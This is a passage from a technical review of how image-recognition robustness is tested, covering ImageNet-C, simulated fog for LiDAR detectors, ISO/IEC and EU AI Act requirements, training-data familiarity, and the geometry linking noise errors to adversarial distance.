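| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
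| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by almost a quarter, but relative mCE rose slightly. ResNet-50 made 19.6 fewer errors than AlexNet per 100 clean images and about 18 fewer per 100 damaged ones. Damage added about 35 percentage points to AlexNet's error rate and 37 to ResNet-50's. ResNet-50 did better on damaged images almost entirely because it did better on images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich called classifiers with a "superhuman" reputation "decidedly subhuman" and concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed.

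The lower half of the table is more encouraging. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but had a lower mCE. ResNeXt-50's clean error was only one point lower than ResNet-50's, but its mCE was 8.5 points lower. DenseNets and ResNeXts pass information between their layers in richer ways than earlier designs, and in both families the larger version was more robust. These comparisons are good evidence for one part of the view, that a corruption test can reveal differences that don't show up in clean accuracy. They don't establish that the same differences would appear with real cameras. That would require a comparison with real images.

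When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a noise-removing filter in front of ResNet-50, its mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They think the filter also removed fine detail from images that had little or no noise, which cancelled the gains on noisy ones. A test with noise alone might well have missed this harm and made the filter look like an improvement. The filter might still be an improvement for a camera that produces almost nothing but grainy images, so its value depends on how often each kind of corruption occurs in use.

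These figures are old. Image classifiers soon scored well below ResNeXt-101's 62.2, with Xie and colleagues' EfficientNet-L2, also from 2019, reaching 42.5 on the larger-image version of the benchmark. That result is now seven years old and is weak evidence of how the best models of 2026 perform. Newer tests are also hard to place on the same scale. For example, Saxena and colleagues' 2026 test of models that answer questions about images does not use AlexNet as its baseline.

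### Random point loss as imitation fog

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) tests a network that merges camera images and LiDAR points into one top-down map and locates objects on it. The data come from nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. The collection has too few cases of severe fog, rain or dirty lenses for a controlled comparison, so the study uses simulated ones instead.

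To imitate fog and rain, their program deleted a fixed share of the LiDAR points, chosen uniformly at random. They did not retrain the network. The table gives its mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rewards a detector for finding objects and penalises false detections:

| LiDAR points deleted | 0% | 30% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR alone | 64.7 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 48.1 | 34.1 |
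| LiDAR and clean camera | 68.5 | 67.3 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 59.1 | 50.1 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that LiDAR is fairly robust to moderate point loss but that its reliability falls sharply under severe loss. With LiDAR alone, deleting the first 60% of the points lowered mAP by 7.7 points, while going from 80% to 90% lowered it by another 14.0. Part of this contrast comes from measuring deletions as a percentage of the original points, because the step from 80% to 90% halves the number that remain. But the drop in mAP per halving also grows, from an average of about 6 points over the first 60% of deletions to 9 between 60% and 80% and 14 between 80% and 90%.

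In the same study, adding the camera raised mAP by 3.8 with all the LiDAR points present and by 16.0 with 90% of them missing. The camera would probably also make a bigger difference under any fault that thins the LiDAR data but leaves the camera working, such as a failing scanner.

In the opposite test, the program blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns of real dirt on car cameras. This cut the combined system's mAP only from 68.5 to 65.7, although the camera-only score fell from 35.6 to 20.9. Kumar and colleagues infer that the network relies more on LiDAR. That is plausible, but the two kinds of damage have no common scale, and deleting 90% of the points may be more severe than the blurring.

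The results are much weaker as a forecast of performance in fog. Kumar and colleagues use 90% deletion to represent dense fog or heavy rain, but they don't compare this setting with measurements from either, so an engineer can't convert it into a visibility in metres. They also note that bad weather shortens a LiDAR's range, whereas uniform deletion thins near and distant objects at the same rate. The test could therefore overstate or understate the effect of real fog, which might leave nearly all the points on a nearby car and remove every point on a distant one.

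Another problem with the combined system's score of 50.1 is that it depends on the camera having a perfect view in fog dense enough to remove nine tenths of the laser returns. The score tables contain no case with both sensors degraded. Degrading one sensor at a time makes it easy to trace a loss to its cause, but weather affects all the sensors on a car at once, and the combined loss need not equal the sum of the separate losses.

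### What the international standards ask for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a joint series, numbered 24029, on the robustness of neural networks. Its overview, ISO/IEC (2021), is a technical report with no binding requirements. It sorts methods for assessing robustness into statistical tests on data, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials. The second part, ISO/IEC (2023), covers formal proofs.

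Corruption tests belong to the statistical group. The overview's basic method is to measure performance on a reference set and again under changed conditions, and to call the system robust if the drop is small enough. The overview says that no general method exists for checking whether test data are relevant, and that this often depends on human judgement. The standards therefore have the same problem as ImageNet-C.

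A more demanding document is the third part, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment as a draft in December 2025. Its examples include adding Gaussian or uniform noise to images and randomly swapping neighbouring characters in text. In the draft, however, the test starts from the intended use. The developer has to:

- describe the conditions in which the system will work and the disturbances it is likely to meet there
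- set a pass mark before the test and justify it in writing
- test each disturbance separately where possible, and also test meaningful combinations
- regularly collect representative data once the system is in use, and check them against the same pass marks.

Under these rules, an ImageNet-C score would not be enough on its own, because the developer would have to explain why the benchmark's 15 corruption types suit the product. A car maker relying on a test like the BEVFusion test would probably need to add runs with both sensors degraded. The last requirement is perhaps the most valuable, since data from real use can show whether the simulated damage was a good substitute for real conditions.

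The draft gives no numerical pass marks, which is reasonable for a document that covers systems ranging from heart monitors to speech recognition. But its rule for tests based on a drop in performance passes any system whose drop is below the threshold, however inaccurate it is. With a limit of 10 percentage points, a classifier that falls from 95% to 84% fails, while one that falls from 70% to 62% passes, even though the second is wrong more than twice as often on damaged inputs. A developer can avoid this by also setting a minimum accuracy on damaged inputs.

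### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires "high-risk" systems to be robust, a category that includes AI in medical devices and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. These systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings (European Commission, *Article 15*). A separate paragraph covers deliberate attacks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, match the resilience requirement to non-adversarial robustness, which includes robustness to noise and to distribution shift, and the requirement on attacks mainly to adversarial robustness. A random corruption test is therefore evidence that a system meets the first requirement, but very poor evidence that it meets the second, because models behave so differently when the damage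 is chosen deliberately.

Article 15 prescribes no particular test or score, but directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must include a system's accuracy level and accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, but the article does not require the same for robustness scores. The required level of robustness is open to interpretation, since one paragraph requires an "appropriate" level and another requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues interpret the second requirement as specifying what the first means. They add that the level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the Act allows some remaining risk.

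They also point out that the duty applies to the whole system, while most robustness research tests only the model. Article 15 allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup plans. A vehicle-inspection camera that performs poorly in fog might comply if the system detects the fog and hands over to a person. A good corruption score for the network doesn't rule out faults in the sensor software or the handover.

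Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. A provider who follows a standard that the Commission has accepted as "harmonised" is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. Following an ISO/IEC document does not by itself create this presumption. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write standards for the Act by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

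The delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 15, which were due to start in August 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as education, employment or law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The Act mostly does not apply directly to some products, now including machinery, but the laws for their own sectors will include corresponding requirements.

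Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

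## The view that the tests measure what training has already covered

A network may do well on damaged images because it can recognise objects under many kinds of damage, or because its training images contained similar damage. A corruption score alone doesn't show which. Several research groups have argued that the second explanation accounts for much of the success in published scores. If they are right, a high score is weak evidence of how well the network will handle damage unlike any in its training images.

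This is why benchmarks have rules against training on the test corruptions. But similar damage can get into the training images in other ways, sometimes without the developer knowing.

### Networks trained on one distortion at a time

The main early evidence comes from Geirhos and colleagues' 2018 laboratory study. They used 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%. People saw each image for a fifth of a second, then saw a patch of noise that limited further visual processing, and then chose a class. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six participants, and the experiments produced 82,880 answers in total.

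The researchers then trained networks similar to ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion. Each network consistently beat people on the distortion it had trained on. The network trained on uniform noise failed on salt-and-pepper noise, as described earlier, and the one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at chance on uniform noise.

Training on a wider range of distortions did not solve the problem. Two more networks each trained on eight distortions, with one type of noise left out. Both reached high accuracy on all eight, but only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, where a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the number of possible distortions is unlimited, so developers can't train on all of them. People coped with many distortions they had probably never seen, which suggests that a more general ability is possible.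 For salt-and-pepper noise, however, the study has no human data, only informal comparisons.

Training on noise can improve accuracy on other kinds of corruption. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the images. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy on the twelve ImageNet-C corruptions other than noise rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, and accuracy on clean images hardly changed. They note that Geirhos and colleagues used much heavier noise, which may partly explain the near-total failure in 2018.

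Still, most of the improvement was on noise. Accuracy over all 15 corruption types rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, which implies a rise from about 27% to 59% on the three noise types, a gain of 32 points compared with 5 on the other 12 types. Some of those 5 points may come from the overlap that Laugros and colleagues found between noise and several other corruptions.

Laugros and colleagues also tested a network trained with ANT, a method from the same paper by Rusak and colleagues that uses a second network to generate the noise that most disrupts the classifier. On the two corruptions that overlap with nothing in ImageNet-C, painted-over edges and a covered square, the ANT network had corruption errors of 58 and 71, compared with 53 and 63 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Noise training therefore seems to help with a family of related corruptions, but it may make a network worse at handling others.

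### Measuring how closely training resembles the test

A developer can obey the rule against training on test corruptions and still train on something very similar. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, demonstrated this with augmentations, which are random changes to training images. One overlays shifted copies of a picture, so the result looks blurred even though the augmentation contains no blur operation. Networks trained on it did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while random colour changes brought no such gain.

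To measure resemblance, they ran images through an ordinary network and took the numbers in its last hidden layer, which describe an image just before the network chooses a label. For an image $x$, call these numbers $\hat f(x)$. A transformation $t$, such as a blur or a shift, then has the description

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

which is the average change it causes in those numbers. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is

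$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 transformations from the training scheme and the expectation averages over random versions $c$ of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance.

The formula uses the closest training transformation because a network may need only a few relevant examples. Mintun and colleagues checked this by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

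They then trained networks with 512 augmentation schemes, covering every combination of nine basic changes, and tested them on 15 corruptions of small photographs. For 12 of the 15, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, where 1 means the schemes rank in exactly the same order on both measures. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

**ImageNet-C-bar.** If resemblance explains good scores, those scores should get worse on corruptions that don't resemble the usual ones. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that were least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors on the new benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, as on the old one. They also fixed the selection method before looking at how the various training methods performed. The last two columns of this table give each method's advantage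 over ordinary training, in percentage points:

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Advantage, ImageNet-C | Advantage, C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 3.8 |
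| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, while AugMix blends the results of many simple changes. The two performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C-bar, Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its advantage, while AugMix kept about 60%. AutoAugment did much worse than Patch Gaussian on ImageNet-C but slightly better on ImageNet-C-bar.

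Five other networks, whose robustness doesn't come mainly from augmentation, showed no consistent decline on the new corruptions, so these corruptions are not simply harder. Three of the networks improved by 2.3 to 3.4 points, one barely changed and one got worse by 1.1. Every training method in the table still beat ordinary training, so familiarity may not explain all of their advantage.

Even the remaining advantage depends on which corruptions the benchmark contains. Without two of the ten (a type of dark speckle and a checkerboard that hides parts of the image), error is 57.3% for AutoAugment, 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.4% for ordinary training. The dark speckle is similar in concept to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that their distance measure may not have detected the resemblance.

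The amount of noise in training matters as well as the type. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits after replacing a random share of the pixels with random grey values. They varied this share separately for training and testing, and found that the best share for training was close to the share used in the test. They attribute this to networks doing better when their test images come from the same distribution as their training images.

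Rusak and colleagues' results suggest that training on noise closely matched to the test can make a network less accurate on other corruptions. They trained one network on noise at the same five strengths as ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, and another at a single strength of 0.5, which is stronger than any of the five. By the same calculation as before, the matched network's accuracy on the noise types was about 65%, against 59% for the other. On the remaining corruption types its accuracy was 45.2%, against 47.1%, so a buyer who compared only the noise scores would choose the network that does worse on most other kinds of damage.

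The digit experiments also include a striking case of success outside the training conditions. Networks trained with 75% of the pixels replaced had never seen a clean digit, yet they labelled 80% to 90% of clean digits correctly. Averaging helps to explain this. If a pixel has brightness $x$ and the program replaces it with probability $p$ by a value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, its expected value is

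$$(1-p)x+\frac{p}{2}.$$

The average of many noisy images of the digit 3 is therefore a faded version of the average clean 3. Tahmassebpur and colleagues show mathematically that, under very heavy noise, wide networks of this kind approach the rule of choosing the class whose average training image is most similar to the input. This rule also works on clean digits, but it would probably be much less useful for photographs, where a dog can appear anywhere in the frame and in any pose.

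### Damage already present in web images

Restrictions on augmentation work only if the original training images are free of the corruptions used in the test. Many newer networks learn from hundreds of millions of images collected automatically from the web with little filtering. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. A network trained on this collection has probably seen much of what ImageNet-C tests, even if its developers added no corruption themselves. Its score could therefore reflect familiarity with these corruptions or a general ability to handle corrupted images.

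To test such networks on less familiar damage, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that they expected to be very rare on the web:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- **Vertical lines** redraws the image as short coloured strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with between 150 and 1,000 squares, circles, stars and other figures.
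- **Stickers** pastes on between 100 and 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** changes the brightness of the squares in a grid, in a checkerboard pattern.

LAION-C applies each distortion at five strengths to 273 photographs in each of 16 classes, which gives about 131,000 images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on it. The models' scores were close together on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C but widely spread on LAION-C.

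The LAION-C paper also compares image collections using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the average and spread of a network's internal features differ between two collections. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, so LAION-C is further from typical web images.

This is good evidence that the distortions are unusual, but not that they are absent from training. The distance compares whole collections, whereas Mintun and colleagues' mixing experiment suggests that a small share of similar images can be enough. Photo mosaics and deliberately glitched pictures exist online, and one image in 10,000 would be 40,000 images in a collection of this size. Lower scores don't show that the distortions are absent either, because the damage may be more severe. The geometric shapes hide about 62% of the object at the lowest strength and 93%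 at the highest.

Li and colleagues checked that the images still contain enough information to identify the object. They took a network trained on web images and trained it further on more than 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its average accuracy on LAION-C rose from 57% to 88%, and on the strongest vertical lines it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Since the network and the test stayed the same, this also directly measures how much exposure to the distortions can help. But the network could already handle much of this damage before the extra training, since 57% is far above the 6.25% expected from guessing.

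ImageNet-C still has some use for comparing models. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, the two benchmarks therefore rank about 83% of model pairs in the same order.

### How people compare

Li and colleagues also tested 19 students, who gave 11,400 answers in total. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, much longer than in the 2018 study, and then had two seconds to choose one of the 16 classes. The models in this table are the best among those with published scores for each distortion:

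| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. People averaged 47.0%, and the best human results averaged 55.2%. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the 55.2% must combine results from different people. Two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

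In 2018, people outperformed the networks on nearly every distortion. If LAION-C's distortions really are new to the models, familiarity can't be the only reason networks have improved since then.

The best model and the best person have similar scores on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images. Each student answered about 300 questions per distortion, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so these small gaps could be due to chance. The models' overall lead comes from the other three distortions.

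Two of those three cover much of the object, so the models may be relying on the visible background. A network that labels an image "boat" because it contains a strip of water will often be right on such a test, but could make errors elsewhere. Li and colleagues also suggest that some models benefit from a training task in which they fill in hidden parts of images. Such training would be another way for the test to be familiar, but this doesn't explain all the results. The larger version of BEiT-v2, which was trained on such a task, scored 43.8% on stickers but only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

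Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model and a person fail on the same images. Li and colleagues measure this with error consistency,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. Suppose a model and a person are each right on 60% of images. By chance they would agree on $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$. If they agree on 70%, then $\kappa=0.18/0.48$, or about 0.38. Between the models and people, $\kappa$ reached only about 0.4, where 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

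*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people's errors agree more with other people's than with almost any model's, and that human accuracy varies less across distortions. A model that beats people on average can therefore fail on damage that a person would hardly notice, and its developers can't reliably predict such failures by looking at the damage.

### When familiarity is enough

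A score that comes from familiarity with the corruption is good enough for many users. A factory that always uses the same camera needs a network that copes with that camera's noise, and it matters little whether that ability comes from training on similar images or from something more general. Geirhos and colleagues' specialist networks did extremely well on the distortions they were trained on, and the digit experiments support matching the training noise to the noise expected in use.

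In a hypothetical example, a camera's damaged images have sensor grain in 95% of cases and dead pixels in 5%. A specialist network gets 75% right on grain and 12% on dead pixels, while a generalist gets 65% right on both. Overall, the specialist is right on about 72% of damaged images and the generalist on 65%. The specialist is the better choice unless dead pixels make up more than about 16% of cases. But because it does so poorly on dead pixels, it could misread as many as 88% of a camera's images if the sensor starts to break down. A user who chooses the specialist needs some way to detect that fault.

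Another reply is that exotic distortions are less relevant to practical use. No ordinary camera fault turns a photograph into a mosaic of other photographs. Li and colleagues accept that new distortions may have to be "highly artificial" to be unfamiliar to web-trained models, and they offer those in LAION-C as a substitute for unforeseen problems. That is a reasonable aim, but a model that can recognise a dog behind hundreds of stickers may not be able to recognise one through a cracked lens. For someone who knows what damage to expect, an ordinary noise or blur test is probably more informative than LAION-C.

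Training on a kind of corruption doesn't guarantee that a model will handle it well, either. Saxena and colleagues found that resampling and geometric distortions, such as enlarging a low-resolution image, caused the largest drops in performance for models that answer questions about images. Resized pictures are common on the web, so these models have almost certainly trained on many of them. The test may use stronger versions than are common online, but the result is still a reason not to assume that web training has prepared models for everyday damage.

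### Separating coverage from generalisation

The most direct test would be to remove the relevant damage from the training images, retrain the network and see how far the score falls. Researchers have run a similar test on drawings and paintings with CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed 8.3 million training images that were more similar to a set of test sketches than any ImageNet training image was. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained on ImageNet with similar accuracy on photographs would be expected to reach about 14%, so the removed images explained little of CLIP's advantage.

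But many other drawings were still in the training set. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, therefore trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and similar images, and trained CLIP on 57 million photographs alone. This version of CLIP had an accuracy of 17.8% on drawings and paintings, against 39.6% for a version trained on the same number of randomly chosen web images. The two versions did about equally well on photographs. Replacing 13 million of the photographs with drawings and paintings raised accuracy on such images to 40.8%. More than half of CLIP's accuracy on drawings and paintings thus depended on having seen the general style, even though near-copies of the test images mattered little.

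An equivalent experiment for noise would compare a network trained only on clean web images with one trained on an ordinary mixture of the same size. Generalisation would be the better explanation if the two scored about the same on Gaussian noise, and coverage would be the better one if the network trained on clean images did much worse. Sorting the images would be difficult because many ordinary photographs have some grain, and there is no clear line between clean and noisy. An easier version would start with the cleanest images available and add known shares of noisy ones, perhaps 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Mintun and colleagues' mixing experiment suggests that even the smallest share might bring much of the benefit.

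Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model or inspect its training images, but they can test it on new types of corruption. Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping some types back for a final test, as developers do with some images. For a fair comparison, a tester could adjust the new corruption until people find it as hard as a familiar one. If the model then does much worse on the new corruption, familiarity has probably raised its score on the old one. However, the new corruption might instead hide a feature that the model relies on more than people do. Using several new corruptions would reduce that risk. Testers would also have to keep inventing them, because published examples can end up in the web data that later models learn from.

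## The view that random noise measures how close errors lie

Ford and colleagues used the rate at which a network misclassifies noisy images to estimate how small a change to an undamaged image is enough to make the network fail. On this view, a Gaussian-noise test is a quick way to measure the distance from an image to the nearest error, and a network that rarely fails under random noise should also be harder to attack.

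### From an error rate to a distance

An image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The error set is the set of points that the network labels wrongly. The distance between two images is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

Suppose that the error set near an image $x_0$ has a flat edge, or decision boundary, at distance $d$. Let $u$ be the direction, of length 1, that runs straight from $x_0$ to this boundary. Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ carries the image across when the part of the noise along $u$ exceeds $d$. That part is $\sum_i u_i\epsilon_i$, which has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2\sum_i u_i^2=\sigma^2$. The error rate is therefore

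$$\mu=\mathbb{P}\Big(\sum_i u_i\epsilon_i>d\Big)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

For an error rate of 1% at $\sigma=0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. Photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset have 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions, so a typical noisy copy lies $\sigma\sqrt{n}=0.1\sqrt{3072}=5.54$ from the original. A well-chosen change can therefore cause an error at about 1/24 of the distance at which random noise causes one only 1% of the time.

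The gap comes from the number of dimensions. Noise spreads over all 3,072 of them and moves the input a distance of only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change in the direction of the boundary. In three dimensions, the typical noisy copy would be only 0.17 from the original input, closer than the error is.

The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At $\sigma=0.1$, an error rate of 0.1% implies a distance of 0.31, and a rate of one in a million implies 0.48. Reducing the rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance.

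The formula applies to one image at a time, so an average error rate over a test set would be misleading if a few images caused most of the errors. Ford and colleagues checked for this in a CIFAR-10 network that they trained and tested with noise at $\sigma=0.1$. About 40% of the test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, so the errors were not confined to a few difficult images.

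### A bound that needs no flat boundary

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from geometry, makes no assumption about the network. Suppose a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image falls in the error set, with $\mu$ below one half. Let $m$ be the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error. Then

$$m\le-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

and the two sides are equal when the boundary is flat. A flat edge leaves as few noisy copies as possible close to the error set, and any other shape with the same error rate brings at least as many close to it.

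A fuller version of the theorem gives the share of noisy copies that lie within any distance $r$ of an error. This share is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r/\sigma\big).$$

When $r=m$, the share is one half. Since $\Phi^{-1}(1/2)=0$, the bound on the median follows. In the example above, at least 9% of the noisy copies lie within 0.1 of an error, at least half within 0.23, and at least 95% within 0.4.

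The theorem limits how far noisy images can be from errors, but not how far the clean image can be. Suppose a network is right on everything within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong on everything beyond. Noise at $\sigma=0.1$ has a mean length of about 5.54 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies fall outside that radius. Half of the copies are within about 0.16 of an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from the nearest one. Real networks are unlikely to have such a boundary, but a 1% error rate under noise is compatible with a distance of either 0.23 or 5.71 from the clean image to the nearest error, so the shape of the boundary has to be measured.

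### How closely real networks fit

Ford and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks and three CIFAR-10 networks, one of which had undergone adversarial training, which adds worst-case perturbations to the training images. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which changes the image in small steps chosen to increase the network's error.

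Most of the reported medians, each taken over a group of 50 images, lie close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. Both adversarial training and noise training raised the tolerable noise level and the distance to the nearest error, which is good evidence that the two quantities are related.

To compare the networks with the limit set by the isoperimetric inequality, the researchers drew 1,000 noisy copies of each image and searched for an error near each copy. In all five networks, the distances to these errors were close to the largest that the theorem allows. Improving the boundary's shape could therefore add little distance, and the main way to move errors farther from noisy images is to make fewer errors in noise. However, the search may have missed nearer errors, in which case the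 true distances are shorter and the networks are not as close to the limit.

The fit is looser for single images. In one ImageNet example with $\sigma=0.08$, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", which implies an error at a distance of 0.246. A search for a single wrong label found an error at 0.189, and a search that accepted any wrong label found one at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side, so unless the network failed that often, the boundary there must be curved.

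In a CIFAR-10 example, by contrast, the search found an error at a distance of 0.159, farther away than the predicted 0.081. The published error rate for this example, 0.21%, seems to be a misprint for 2.1%, because 0.21% would give a prediction of 0.115, which is also below 0.159.

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured boundary curvature and distance more directly, around CIFAR-10 test images. They found curvature of both signs at every boundary point they examined, so the boundaries were not exactly flat, though adversarial training made them flatter. The boundary also stayed close to an image in many perpendicular directions, and its distance grew smoothly as they added directions. These results count against the idea that nearby errors are isolated pockets or sharp spikes, and they make a flat boundary a reasonable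 first approximation.

Even slight curvature can matter, however, because noise moves an image in thousands of directions at once. Suppose the boundary bends away from the image with an average curvature $\bar\kappa$ over the $n-1$ directions that run along it. To a good approximation, a noisy copy then meets the boundary farther out by

$$\tfrac12(n-1)\sigma^2\bar\kappa.$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, $n=3{,}072$ and a curvature of 0.01 (that of a sphere of radius 100), this comes to 0.15. The flat-boundary formula would then give a distance of about 0.39 for an error that is actually 0.23 away. If the boundary bent towards the image by the same amount, the formula would give 0.08.

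This may help explain why the adversarially trained network fitted the formula worst in 2019, even though Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training flattens boundaries. They measured curvature at boundary points close to the image, but noisy copies lie much farther away, where the boundary may curve differently.

### Where the reading fails

A network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is a clear exception. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small changes in each pixel, apparently by teaching it to round greys to black or white. Rounding cancels small changes, but larger noise can push a pixel to the wrong side of the threshold. Ford and colleagues measured the network's accuracy under Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.3$ as 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ranking the two by these scores would wrongly suggest that the ordinary network was more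 resistant to small changes.

Distance to the nearest error is also a poor predictor of accuracy under corruptions other than noise. At the highest severity of contrast loss, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same study labelled 85.7% of images correctly and the adversarially trained one 55.3%. A network trained on Gaussian noise at $\sigma=0.1$ labelled 19.4% correctly, although the same training had raised accuracy on shot noise from 59.3% to 91.8%. Lowering contrast moves an image far in one particular direction, and the noise training had apparently made the network less accurate on images moved in that direction.

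There is no equivalent formula for text or point clouds. Changing "t" to "K" has no intermediate steps, and a point is either present or deleted. The failure rate under random deletion gives no estimate of how few well-chosen deletions would cause an error.

The link between noise and distance is still useful for exposing defences that don't work. Ford and colleagues tested several published methods for protecting ImageNet networks from attack, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Other researchers had already shown that these methods only make errors harder for standard searches to find. A developer can run this check in minutes. Failing it is a reason to doubt a defence, but passing is much weaker evidence that the defence works.

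### Failures that random draws miss

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 noisy copies of an image and the network labels all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is $\pi$ and the draws are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-\pi)^{1000}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$\pi=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx0.30\%.$$

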